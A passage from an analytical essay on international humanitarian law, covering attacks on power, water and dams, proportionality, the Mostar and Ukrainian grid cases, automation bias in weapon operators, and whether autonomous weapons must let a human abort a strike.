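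There are three exceptions. An attacker may destroy supplies that feed only the enemy's armed forces. It may also attack an object that directly supports military action in some other way, such as an irrigation ditch that soldiers use as a trench, unless the attack would be expected to leave civilians so short of food or water that they starve or have to move. Finally, a state defending its own territory against invasion may destroy supplies in areas it controls if imperative military necessity requires it.

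In the same award, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission also applied Article 54 to a reservoir at Harsile, in the desert about 17 kilometres from the Eritrean city of Assab. Ethiopian aircraft attacked it on three days in February 1999 and once in June 2000. An Ethiopian air force officer testified that losing the water would have limited Eritrea's military operations, and he named units that Ethiopia believed drank from the reservoir. Eritrea's witnesses said that the army had its own wells and that the reservoir was Assab's only source of drinking water. The Commission had no doubt that Ethiopia knew how much the city depended on the reservoir.

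The bombs did no lasting damage, but the Commission still found the attacks unlawful. The Protocol had not bound the two states in their dealings with each other, so the Commission had to decide whether this part of Article 54 had become customary law by 1999. It concluded that it had, mainly because none of the Protocol's 160 parties had rejected the prohibition, though two had made statements about its scope. Britain stressed that it covers only attacks with the specific purpose of denying sustenance, and France reserved the right to attack supplies used solely by armed forces. The United States, though not a party, had accepted a similar customary rule in an annotated naval handbook.

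The purpose requirement leaves a large gap. A commander who bombs a reservoir to deprive a garrison and a city of water breaks the rule, even if the aim is to force the garrison to retreat. But if the commander bombs a power station to black out an airfield, and the city's water pumps stop as a side effect, Article 54 probably does not apply on the British reading. The ICRC's study of customary law proposes a rule without the purpose requirement, but the Commission declined to endorse that rule.

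### Dams, dykes and nuclear power stations

Article 56 gives dams, dykes and nuclear power stations special protection by banning attacks that may release floodwater or radiation and cause severe losses among civilians. The ban also covers attacks on other military objectives at or near these sites that could have the same result.

A nuclear power station can lose its protection only if it supplies electricity in regular, significant and direct support of military operations. A dam or dyke must give the same kind of support and also be used for something other than its normal function. In both cases, an attack must be the only feasible way to end the support. Even when protection is lost, the ordinary rules on proportionality and precautions still apply, and the attacker must take all practical precautions against releasing dangerous forces.

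Britain and France qualified these obligations when they ratified the Protocol. Both said they could not give absolute protection to installations that contribute to an enemy's war effort, but undertook to take precautions against severe civilian losses. Britain added that it would attack such an installation directly only on the authority of a high level of command. Under that undertaking, an operator who discovered that a British drone was heading for a dam without such authority would have to stop it. The United States does not accept Article 56 as customary law and applies the ordinary rules on attacks. The ICRC's study describes a more modest customary duty than the treaty's, requiring particular care to avoid a release of dangerous forces and the severe losses that would follow.

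Nuclear reactors need power for cooling even after they shut down, and if the outside supply fails they depend on backup generators. Article 56 can cover a transformer yard beside a reactor because the yard is "in the vicinity" of the plant. Whether it covers a transformer 80 kilometres away on the same line is much less clear. An attacker would still have to include the danger to the reactor in the proportionality assessment.

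### What counts as foreseeable harm

The proportionality rule applies to all these targets, and to ordinary bridges and power stations that have no special protection. The ICRC sets no limit of time or distance on the reverberating effects that attackers must weigh, provided that the attack would cause them and they are reasonably foreseeable. For example, a death two weeks later in another town can count.

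Harm is "reasonably foreseeable" if a reasonable person with the available information would expect it, even if the attacker cannot predict which patient will die. This depends on details such as how much fuel a hospital has for its generators, how long repairs will take and how cold the weather is. If the first strikes on a grid have stopped water pumps across a city, those planning the next ones can hardly claim that the same result was unforeseeable.

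The United States takes a narrower position and does not require its forces to weigh mere inconvenience, temporary disruption to civilian life or harm that is too remote. The treaty gives this some support, because it lists civilian death, injury and damage to civilian objects but not inconvenience. But a power cut that inconveniences one household can kill somebody in another who relies on a ventilator. The attacker therefore has to estimate how often the power cut will be fatal, rather than dismiss the whole effect as disruption.

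It is harder to say whether civilians' loss of the installation itself counts in assessing proportionality. In the Hirgigo case, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission held that it did not need to assess proportionality because Eritrea had alleged no civilian casualties and the damaged plant was a military objective. Van Houtte, by contrast, counted the benefits civilians expected from the plant and the cost and time of repairing it, and on that basis found the attack disproportionate.

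The majority's view is reasonable if it means only that the attacker need not weigh the value of the turbines. It would go too far if it also excluded the illness and deaths caused by the loss of electricity, because those are harms to civilians in the ordinary sense, whatever the legal status of the power station.

### The Old Bridge of Mostar

The ICTY had to consider how the loss of a bridge affected the people who depended on it. On 8 November 1993, a Bosnian Croat tank shelled the Old Bridge in Mostar, Bosnia, all day and left it close to collapse. The bridge was nearly 500 years old. The Bosnian army used it to move troops and supplies, and residents used it to reach food and medicine. *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Prlić et al*, a case study by Tribess in the ICRC's online casebook, reproduces the main passages of the judgments.

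In 2013, the trial judges found that the bridge was a military target because destroying it cut off almost all of the Bosnian army's supplies. A majority still held that the attack was disproportionate, because it left the Muslim enclave on the right bank almost completely isolated and had a severe psychological effect on Mostar's Muslims. The court convicted the accused of wanton destruction not justified by military necessity.

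The presiding judge, Jean-Claude Antonetti, could not see how proportionality applied. If the bridge was a military objective, he wrote, the attackers had to destroy it, and "there is no such thing as proportionate destruction". That is true of the bridge itself, but it does not address the harm to people who needed the bridge to get food. *Was the destruction of Old Mostar Bridge a war crime?*, an article on the website JusticeInfo, criticizes the majority's reasoning, saying that nobody knows how the judges weighed the physical, psychological and cultural harm against the military gain.

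In 2017, the appeal judges reversed the finding on the bridge. They reasoned that its destruction offered a definite military advantage, so it could not by itself be wanton destruction without military necessity. They added that the trial judges had not found that the attack destroyed any other property. Judge Fausto Pocar dissented, arguing that the majority had confused a lawful target with a lawful attack. In his view, a disproportionate attack is always unlawful, so military necessity can never justify it.

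Pocar's objection is convincing as a statement of the law on attacks. But the appeal judgment concerned only the elements of one crime, which required large-scale destruction of property. The appeal judges did not rule that the isolation of civilians is irrelevant to proportionality, so an operator should not read the judgment as permission to ignore the people who would be cut off by the loss of a bridge.

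### One strike or the whole campaign

The trial judges in the Mostar case also took account of a second bridge, at Kamenica, which the same forces destroyed a few days later. Its loss left no way to cross the river in the city. This raises a difficulty for any attack on a network, because the harm from one strike may depend on other strikes.

Suppose three power lines serve a city that can manage with one. If an attacker judges each strike separately, the first two seem almost harmless, and the third accounts for the whole blackout. If the attacker planned all three from the start, the blackout was foreseeable before the first strike. The operator of the weapon sent against the third line needs to know that the other two are already down.

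States that judge military advantage for the attack "as a whole" can count the combined effect of such strikes, and the ICRC would allow this if the strikes together are meant to destroy a single composite objective. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission went much further at Hirgigo when it referred to the armed conflict as a whole, but it was interpreting the definition of a military objective, not the proportionality rule. If attackers used the same measure for proportionality, they could weigh the value of winning the war against the harm from each strike.

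An attacker who counts the military advantage of destroying a whole system should also count the civilian harm from losing all of it. A commander who describes a national grid as one composite objective should weigh its military value against the harm from a national blackout, not the harm from losing one transformer.

### The warrants over Ukraine's electricity grid

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offences, has applied these rules to a campaign against a power grid. In March 2024 it issued warrants over strikes on Ukraine's electricity infrastructure for two Russian commanders: Sergei Kobylash, who had commanded Russia's long-range aviation, and Admiral Viktor Sokolov (Khan, 2024, *Statement by Prosecutor Karim A.A. Khan KC*). In June it also issued warrants for Sergei Shoigu, defence minister at the time of the strikes, and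 Valery Gerasimov, chief of the general staff.

The ICC's *Situation in Ukraine* (2024), the press release on the June warrants, covers missile strikes on numerous power plants and substations from at least 10 October 2022 until at least 9 March 2023. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were directed against civilian objects and that, for any installations that may have been military objectives, the expected civilian harm was "clearly excessive" compared with the anticipated military advantage. They also found reasonable grounds to believe that the campaign was a crime against humanity because it intentionally caused great suffering or serious injury.

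Under this reasoning, even if Russia could show that a particular plant powered military factories or railways, it would still have to answer the finding on excessive harm. The Star's *International Criminal Court issues arrest warrants for Russia's Shoigu and Gerasimov* (2024) reports that Russia has repeatedly called Ukraine's energy infrastructure a legitimate military target and denies targeting civilians.

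Renault (2026), in *Strategy of darkness*, a commentary for the International Bar Association, attributes the finding of excessive harm to the scale of the blackouts, which affected millions of people, and to the timing of the strikes in winter. This is plausible, but the court has kept the warrants secret, and its press release does not explain how the judges weighed the harm. Renault overstates the decision by describing it as a ruling that clarifies the law, because an arrest warrant requires only "reasonable grounds to believe", far less than the proof needed for a conviction. The crime of causing excessive harm also has a higher threshold than the proportionality rule in Additional Protocol I, since the harm must be "clearly" excessive in relation to the "overall" advantage, so an operator may have to stop a strike even if carrying it out would not be a war crime.

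The ICC cannot hold a trial without the accused. Renault judged in June 2026 that arrests over the June 2024 warrants remained unlikely while Vladimir Putin was in power, because Russia is not a member of the court. Member states must arrest the suspects if they enter their territory. The US has since increased its pressure on the court. *US sanctions court that seeks to arrest Putin, prompts backlash* (Sukhov, 2026) reported US sanctions on the ICC on 9 October. In November, the legal scholar Michael Schmitt was still examining whether the strikes amount to a war crime and a crime against humanity, in *Russia’s Strikes on Ukraine’s Energy Infrastructure as a Crime Against Humanity*.

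The strikes have continued too. UNN's *International Criminal Court receives request to arrest Russian officials* (2026) describes an appeal by Lithuania's foreign minister for further warrants, which the prosecutor's office passed to its Ukraine investigators. The Ukrainian news agency also reports a count of 217 attacks on the energy sector between the start of 2026 and 4 February, or about six a day, which it attributes to Ukrainian Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko. The count comes from one of the warring parties and measures attacks, not civilian harm. A proportionality assessment would require data on how many people lost heat or water, for how long, and how many became ill or died as a result.

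### Facts that would oblige an operator to stop

An operator does not have to stop an attack on a lawful target merely because it will cut power to nearby homes. The duty to cancel or suspend the attack depends on more specific facts, and the law is less settled on some of these than on others.

| What the operator learns | Consequence for the strike | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The installation no longer helps enemy forces, and nothing indicates that it soon will | Stop, because it is a civilian object | Whether economic value to the war effort is enough |
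| The purpose is to deprive civilians, or the enemy side as a whole, of drinking water or food | Stop, unless an exception in Article 54 applies | Whether the ban also covers attacks with another purpose |
| The strike may release floodwater or radiation and cause severe civilian losses | Stop, unless an exception in Article 56 applies | Whether the full ban binds states outside the treaty |
| A hospital or waterworks depends on the target and has no working backup | Stop if the expected harm is now excessive | How remote the harm can be |
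| Earlier strikes have used up the network's spare capacity | Stop if the added harm is now excessive | Which strikes to assess together |
| Earlier strikes have already cut off the enemy's supply | Stop if destroying the target no longer offers a definite advantage, or too little to justify the harm | Whether advantage can be measured across the whole attack |

The expected harm from an attack on a power station can depend on whether a hospital it supplies has backup power. If the hospital has generator fuel for three days and engineers can restore power in one, the expected harm may be small. If the generators have already failed, the operator may have to call off the strike, even though the station's military value is the same.

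## Can an operator notice the danger and stop the weapon in time?

Suppose a hospital's backup generators fail while a drone is flying towards the power station that supplies the hospital. For the operator to stop the strike in time, a sensor or a person must first detect the danger and report it to the operator. The operator must then notice the report, understand it and decide to stop the strike. Finally, the command must reach the drone while it can still turn away or disarm itself.

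The abort window is the time between the first sign that a strike would be unlawful and the last moment at which it can be stopped. If *W* is the length of that window, intervention works only if

*t*(detect) + *t*(send) + *t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(return) + *t*(divert) < *W*

Here *t*(decide) includes the time the operator needs to understand what the sign means. Because the times add up, a faster data link helps little if the operator needs half a minute to understand the situation. A faster weapon leaves less time to stop it, while the operator still needs just as long to decide.

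### A drone, a missile and a swarm

An invented example shows how much depends on the weapon. A bus stops beside a substation when the weapon is 3 kilometres away. The camera takes 1 second to pick up the bus, and the picture takes another second to reach the operator. The operator takes 5 seconds to notice the bus and 10 to decide. The command takes 1 second to reach the weapon, which needs 2 seconds to respond, for a total of 20 seconds.

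When a loitering drone is 3 kilometres from its target and flying towards it at 30 metres per second, the operator has 90 seconds to turn it away, because it can change course until it is 300 metres from the target. For a missile at the same distance, the operator has 10 seconds, because it flies at 250 metres per second and can change course only until it is 500 metres from the target.

| Weapon | Abort window | Time needed | Result |
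|---|---|---|---|
| One slow drone | 90 seconds | 20 seconds | The operator stops it with 70 seconds to spare |
| One fast missile | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | The missile strikes |
| Twenty slow drones, one supervisor | 90 seconds for each drone | 15 to 110 seconds | The supervisor is too late about one time in five |

In the third case, the supervisor watches each drone's video in turn for 5 seconds, so a full round takes 100 seconds. If the bus appears just after the supervisor has moved on, 95 seconds pass before they see that drone's video again. The example assumes that the supervisor then notices the bus immediately and that only one drone has a problem. If news of a blackout cast doubt on all twenty strikes at once, and each decision took 10 seconds, the supervisor could stop only eight in time, unless a single command could halt them all.

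If the drone can circle, the operator can suspend the attack to gain more time to notice danger and intervene. This was not possible with the bombs at the Grdelica bridge. With fast weapons, people have to do nearly all the checking before launch.

### Bias, vigilance and awareness

The operator's steps are the hardest to predict. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides it into errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice from the machine, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert.

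An operator who must approve each strike is more likely to err by approving one that should be rejected, whereas an operator who can only veto strikes is more likely to err by failing to intervene.

Loss of vigilance makes omissions more likely, because people who watch a screen for something that rarely happens tend to miss more as the watch goes on. Operators can also lose situational awareness, which means they no longer clearly understand what is happening around the weapon, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An operator who has left the routine work to the machine may notice an alarm at once but still need a long time to understand it.

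A more reliable weapon can make its operator less likely to notice a mistake. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An operator who has watched a drone choose correctly two hundred times has little reason to expect a mistake on the next flight.

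### What experiments have found

An early experiment resembled the operator's problem because it involved missiles already in the air. The US Navy was designing a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile that controllers could redirect in flight, with as many as 128 missiles in a single strike. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether a computer should recommend which missile to send to a newly discovered target.

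The subjects were 64 engineering undergraduates, who trained for about an hour and a half. Each student worked through two scenarios on paper, one with the computer's ranking of the suitable missiles and one without. For half the students, the ranking was wrong because the scenario included intelligence that the computer's formula could not take into account.

The students decided significantly faster with the ranking. It made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but they made more mistakes when it was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). A wrong ranking did not slow them down, so the conflicting intelligence does not seem to have made them stop and think. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that the next prototype should list the available missiles without recommending one. Their evidence is limited because the students chose between missiles on paper and nobody had to abort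 a strike.

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues studied how people used automation in a missile-planning task. People used it significantly more often when they had less time, but their way of solving the problem did not change significantly.

In a much larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 ordinary adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice said to come from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

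People with the least background in AI, meaning knowledge, familiarity and experience, had a predicted 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The rate peaked at 25% among people with more background, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. People also changed their answers more often when the task was harder.

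These rates measure how often people changed their minds, and some changes were improvements. Participants had identified only about 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 50%, so taking advice from a well-tested system would be sensible.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as skill in the practice rounds, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

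The study confirms that people sometimes accept a machine's error that they could have caught. It also suggests that the rate among civilians may not be a good predictor of the rate among trained officers. The cadets were more willing to change their answers when the adviser had been extensively tested, but testing made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the study cannot show that West Point's training caused this difference. The cadets may have differed from the civilians before they arrived at West Point, and they took the survey three years after the civilians did, when AI was more familiar.

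Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably too high. It would make distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. They say they analyzed only trials where the advice contradicted a person's first answer. But if 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, there would be about 524 trials with advice in total, and the analysis has 516. It therefore seems to count many cadets who already agreed with the AI and had no reason to change their answer.

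None of these experiments tests whether a supervisor can stop a weapon that is about to do something wrong when the machine gives no warning. Kahn and colleagues say that their design could not measure errors of omission, which matter more than errors of commission for an operator who can only veto the weapon's actions.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner by radar, but the captain made the decision to fire. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a review by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American military officer.

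The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The flight lasted seven minutes, and Captain Rogers had less than five minutes to decide after he learned of the possible threat. The aircraft did not answer his ship's warnings.

The crew made two errors about information that the ship's equipment could have provided correctly. A crew member reported a radio identification signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal may have come from another aircraft near the airfield, because an operator had to adjust the equipment by hand to follow the airliner as it flew away. Then an officer reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might. Three others on watch supported him, though perhaps not independently. The airliner was actually above 13,000 feet, higher than the 11,000 feet the officer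 believed it had reached earlier.

The ship had received the correct altitude, but the crew misunderstood the data. They had only 20 to 30 seconds to correct the mistake between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

The chairman found that Aegis had worked as designed and collected accurate data. He recommended better displays, including one showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He also wanted a senior member of the watch team to confirm important reports that arrived just before the captain might fire.

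He did not consider the errors decisive. He thought the captain had acted reasonably in the time available, and that Iran bore the main responsibility because it had started the surface fight and let an airliner fly into it. He was an American commander judging an American crew, and he also relied on the captain's right to treat the aircraft as connected with the gunboats "until proved otherwise". The crew had first labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile", so the captain had more reason to fire with each minute that passed without proof.

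The crew misread accurate measurements. Kahn and colleagues instead say that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew overruled it, but the chairman's review does not support that account. He wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this remained a matter for human judgement.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In the 2003 Iraq war, American operators made the opposite mistake by accepting a machine's wrong identification. On 22 March, a US Army Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the operators believed it was heading for them.

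The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the British board of inquiry into the accident. The weapon's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and did not focus on false alarms. The board found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

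The board also found faults that no member of the crew could have corrected in that minute. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world and were too broad for the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado's identification transponder had failed, probably because of a power loss that the cockpit did not display. The battery lacked one set of identification codes, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The board thought a better picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

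The American account was narrower. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Defense.gov news story, reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The British board also found that the crew had complied with the rules, but it listed the rules themselves among the causes.

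Later in the war, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed the Patriot's record and found that its largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, not this war. Over 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support this.

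Trusting the system was so dangerous because friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles. If the computer had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in a thousand, it would have produced 41 false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so more than four alarms in five would have been false. This error rate is hypothetical, but it shows why an operator needs to know how common real threats are as well as how accurate the machine is.

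Patriot control officers had also lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft after training mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). An army that wants its operators to intervene has to let them practise the judgements involved.

### When the machine is right

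The same air defence crews also show why armed forces want automation. The Defense Science Board judged that the Patriots had destroyed eight of the nine missiles they engaged and had probably destroyed the ninth. None of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Requiring the crews to investigate every alarm at length might have saved the Tornado but let a missile through.

More automation might have helped the crew of the Vincennes judge whether the aircraft was climbing. A computer can work this out from successive radar readings, even during a gun battle. This would not have identified the aircraft as civilian, but it would have removed one false reason for shooting.

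Computer advice can improve human decisions if it is accurate. Cummings and Guerlain describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who received accurate advice did better than those who had no computer aid, but pilots who received wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder therefore recommended that any aid that wasn't perfectly reliable should show pilots the state of the aircraft and let them decide what to do.

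Automation can also free time for checking. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US 18th Airborne Corps, using a program called the Maven Smart System to help find and identify targets, performed comparably to a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. During the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that had previously taken hours or days. Whether this helps civilians depends on whether the armed force uses the time saved to check each target more thoroughly or to attack many more targets with the same few people.

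There is less evidence that changes to training or displays make operators better at stopping attacks. The West Point results are encouraging, but the cadets were identifying pictures of aircraft in a survey. The inquiries into the Vincennes and the Patriot recommended improvements without testing them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots, so good training may not make up for a display that hides the important fact.

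### What the camera cannot show

To recognise a threat to infrastructure, an operator often needs information about places far from the weapon. A drone's camera may show a transformer, a fence and an empty road, but it cannot show that a hospital 15 kilometres away depends on the transformer, or how much fuel is left in the hospital's generators. An operator who relies only on the drone's sensors will never detect the danger, so *t*(detect) is infinite and even a slow weapon will strike before the operator intervenes.

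Software that warns the operator about people near the target would not solve this problem, because it could warn about the bus but not the hospital. An operator who had come to rely on it might then make an error of omission, taking the lack of a warning as a sign that the strike was safe. Many students in the Tomahawk experiment chose wrongly even though they had the deciding fact, which was in intelligence that the computer had not used. An operator attacking a power station may never receive that fact.

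The decision is also harder than with a bus, because nobody can look at a video feed and estimate the likely harm from a blackout in ten seconds.

These dangers usually develop more slowly than a bus arrives. A hospital's connection to the grid may stay the same for years, and its generators may take days to run out of fuel. The abort window can therefore open long before launch if somebody is watching for the right sign. Suppose the hospital reports a generator failure an hour before impact. If the report takes 90 minutes to pass through several headquarters, the operator will learn of it half an hour after the strike. But a message that arrives two minutes before impact could be enough to save the hospital's power if planners have already marked its power supply on the operator's map and agreed that a generator failure must stop the attack.

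## Must an autonomous weapon be built so that a human can stop it?

An operator who learns two minutes before impact that a hospital's generators have failed can act on the news only if the weapon accepts an order to stop. The treaties on armed conflict do not mention autonomous weapons, so lawyers have to infer any such design requirement from the general rules. In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, McFarland argues that the duties in Article 57 fall on people, who must keep the practical ability to carry them out. On this view, they need enough information about the attack and enough power to change what the weapon does. McFarland acknowledges that it is harder to say how much of each is enough.

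### The choice-of-weapon argument

Suppose a commander has two drones that could destroy the same substation. One sends back video and accepts an abort command until it is 300 metres from the target. The other cannot receive any message after launch. If both are equally likely to succeed, choosing the second removes a safeguard for civilians without any military benefit. If that drone then hits a bus, the commander cannot plead that it was impossible to stop, because the first drone was available.

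The ICRC bases this argument on the duty to choose means and methods of attack that reduce civilian harm. It applies the same reasoning to a weapon that makes it impossible to warn civilians, and to a choice between two autonomous weapons when only one allows rapid intervention.

The argument works only if a suitable alternative is available, so by itself it does not forbid an army from using an unstoppable drone when it has nothing else. The ICRC therefore also argues that autonomous weapons must be designed so that users can monitor them and deactivate them in time to cancel or suspend an attack when the law requires it. A weapon that does not allow this must be able to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose. Even the ICRC thus accepts that operators may be unable to stop some lawful weapons. It also wants a treaty to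 settle the matter, and acknowledges that states disagree about which design requirements follow from existing law.

In *Out of the Loop* (2013), the American military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher reached a similar rule by comparing expected harm. They argue that an attacker may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would cause less civilian harm without reducing the chance of success or putting its operator at significant risk. On this test, an abort command matters only as far as it reduces expected harm. If a drone that can be stopped would kill three civilians on average, even allowing for aborted strikes, and a more accurate one that cannot be stopped would kill one, the test favours the more accurate drone.

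The same comparison applies to targets. An attacker who wants to disrupt enemy command briefly must not send an autonomous weapon against electrical substations if cutting transmission lines is feasible, would achieve the same result and would endanger civilians less. Choosing the lines could protect a hospital better than any means of aborting the attack.

### Shells, missiles and mines

Armies have always used weapons they cannot recall. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's remark that this has been true of projectile weapons since humans first threw rocks. If the duty to cancel an attack required the ability to recall the weapon, ordinary artillery would be illegal, and hardly anyone believes it is. The duty to cancel an artillery attack ends when the gunner fires. McFarland adds that states tolerate missiles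 that nobody can guide in flight and mines that nobody watches.

Feasibility limits the duty too. Schmitt and Thurnher count the survival of the weapon and its crew among the relevant military considerations. In their view, an attacker must accept more risk to spare civilians only if a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances would do so. For example, a video link may need a relay aircraft that the enemy could shoot down. The commander may also need that aircraft for a more important task, or for one that would protect more civilians.

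The comparison with a shell is weaker for a weapon that searches for its own target. A gunner aims at a particular place, and the shell usually lands within a minute or two. The Harpy may search for hours before it finds a radar, so the situation has more time to change. People have also checked less before launch.

Mines are a closer comparison, but states have restricted them repeatedly. The ICRC cites a 1907 convention under which certain naval mines had to become harmless if their users lost control of them. A 1996 protocol to the CCW limits how long some landmines can remain active. The Convention on Cluster Munitions permits certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. These rules show that states can agree on such features, but the need to write them into treaties suggests that the general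 law did not clearly require them.

Jensen thinks that all autonomous weapons, unlike shells, must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, using evidence they receive from outside or gather themselves. He treats this partly as a design requirement. He therefore agrees with the ICRC that the weapon must be able to stop, but not that a human must be able to stop it.

### Does the law require a human to decide?

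Jensen argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis without requiring a human to perform it. In his view, a machine may do it if the result complies with the law, and he expects machines may one day do it better. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that there was "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system", though Ney accepts that human control can help armed forces comply with the law. Britain has said that control comes from safeguards throughout a weapon's life, and that direct human involvement in its every action may be neither practical nor desirable. Greece and Germany, by contrast, hold that the law requires some human control over selecting and engaging targets. Jensen concludes from these differences that there is no general requirement of human judgement.

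The treaty's wording poses a difficulty for him, because "those who plan or decide upon an attack" are people. He answers that the phrase includes the commanders who send the weapon, and he extends responsibility to those who develop, review and approve it. People remain responsible even if nobody watches the strike. He borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot bombs a target hidden by bad weather. The pilot relies on the aircraft's systems and on checks at headquarters, and never examines the target.

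The example shows that the person releasing a weapon may add little to the decision, but in that case someone at headquarters has checked the target. The comparison therefore supports using a bomb assigned to one substation much better than it supports using a drone that chooses among several substations nobody has assessed.

Schmitt and Thurnher try to fill this gap by moving the human judgement earlier. A person sets a limit on civilian harm for each kind of target, and the weapon breaks off the attack or requests guidance if its estimate of the harm exceeds that limit. They suggest that one civilian death would generally be a reasonable limit for destroying a tank during intense fighting. Operators might adjust the limit by radio as circumstances change. They acknowledge that the judgement becomes less reliable over time, so using the weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer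 it operates without a human update.

Such a limit would be hard to set for a power station. Existing methods of estimating civilian harm are based on the size of the blast, the buildings nearby and the people likely to be inside. To account for a blackout, the weapon would also need current data on the grid, and someone would have to decide in advance how many deaths would be excessive.

Schmitt and Thurnher also argue that an autonomous weapon may spare civilians better than a human would. It has no instinct for self-preservation, so its makers could program it to hold fire until the enemy shoots at it. It might also have better sensors, or make better decisions when a situation changes quickly. If so, a complete ban would force attackers to use weapons that kill more civilians. They present this as a possibility, not as a measurement of existing machines.

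Even if autonomous weapons prove accurate, that is not an argument against an abort command, because a human veto adds a second chance to avoid a mistake. The veto makes things worse only if the data link makes the weapon easier to detect or defeat, or if operators often stop strikes that would have protected people. Delay is dangerous in air defence, as with the Patriots, but an attacker can often return to a substation because it does not move.

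### Sparing a lawful target

In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), Shany and Shereshevsky defend human control even on the assumption that autonomous weapons may follow the law better than soldiers do. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on lawful targets but never obliges anyone to carry them out. A soldier can decide not to shoot, whereas a machine programmed to attack every lawful target would use force to the full extent the law allows.

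Shany and Shereshevsky give the example of George Orwell, who chose not to shoot an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War. The man was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers, and no longer looked like a "Fascist" to him. Shany and Shereshevsky value the possibility of such a choice in itself, even if the reason is only a whim. They regard it as part of human dignity, both for the person who holds the weapon and for the person who may still hope to be spared. Applied to infrastructure, their argument would protect an operator's freedom not to strike a power station on a freezing night, even if the strike was lawful.

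The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller objects that human feelings can also lead soldiers to kill civilians deliberately. That objection has less force against a veto, because an operator who can only stop strikes cannot order one out of anger. An angry operator may still fail to stop a strike that should not go ahead.

Shany and Shereshevsky's argument faces another difficulty when the target is infrastructure. Orwell saw the man he spared, but the operator of a drone attacking a power station may see only transformers. A commander who has read an estimate of the blackout's effects is better placed to show restraint, and can do so before launch. Shany and Shereshevsky nevertheless want an operator to be able to intervene during the engagement.

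They concede that a dramatic improvement in protecting people could outweigh their argument, and that designers might one day build restraint into the machine. They also find it hard to argue that existing law prohibits autonomous weapons. They look for support in human rights law and in the Martens clause, an old treaty provision that appeals to "the laws of humanity" where no specific rule applies. They therefore make a stronger case for changing the law than for the claim that it already prohibits these weapons.

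### Features that let an operator stop a weapon

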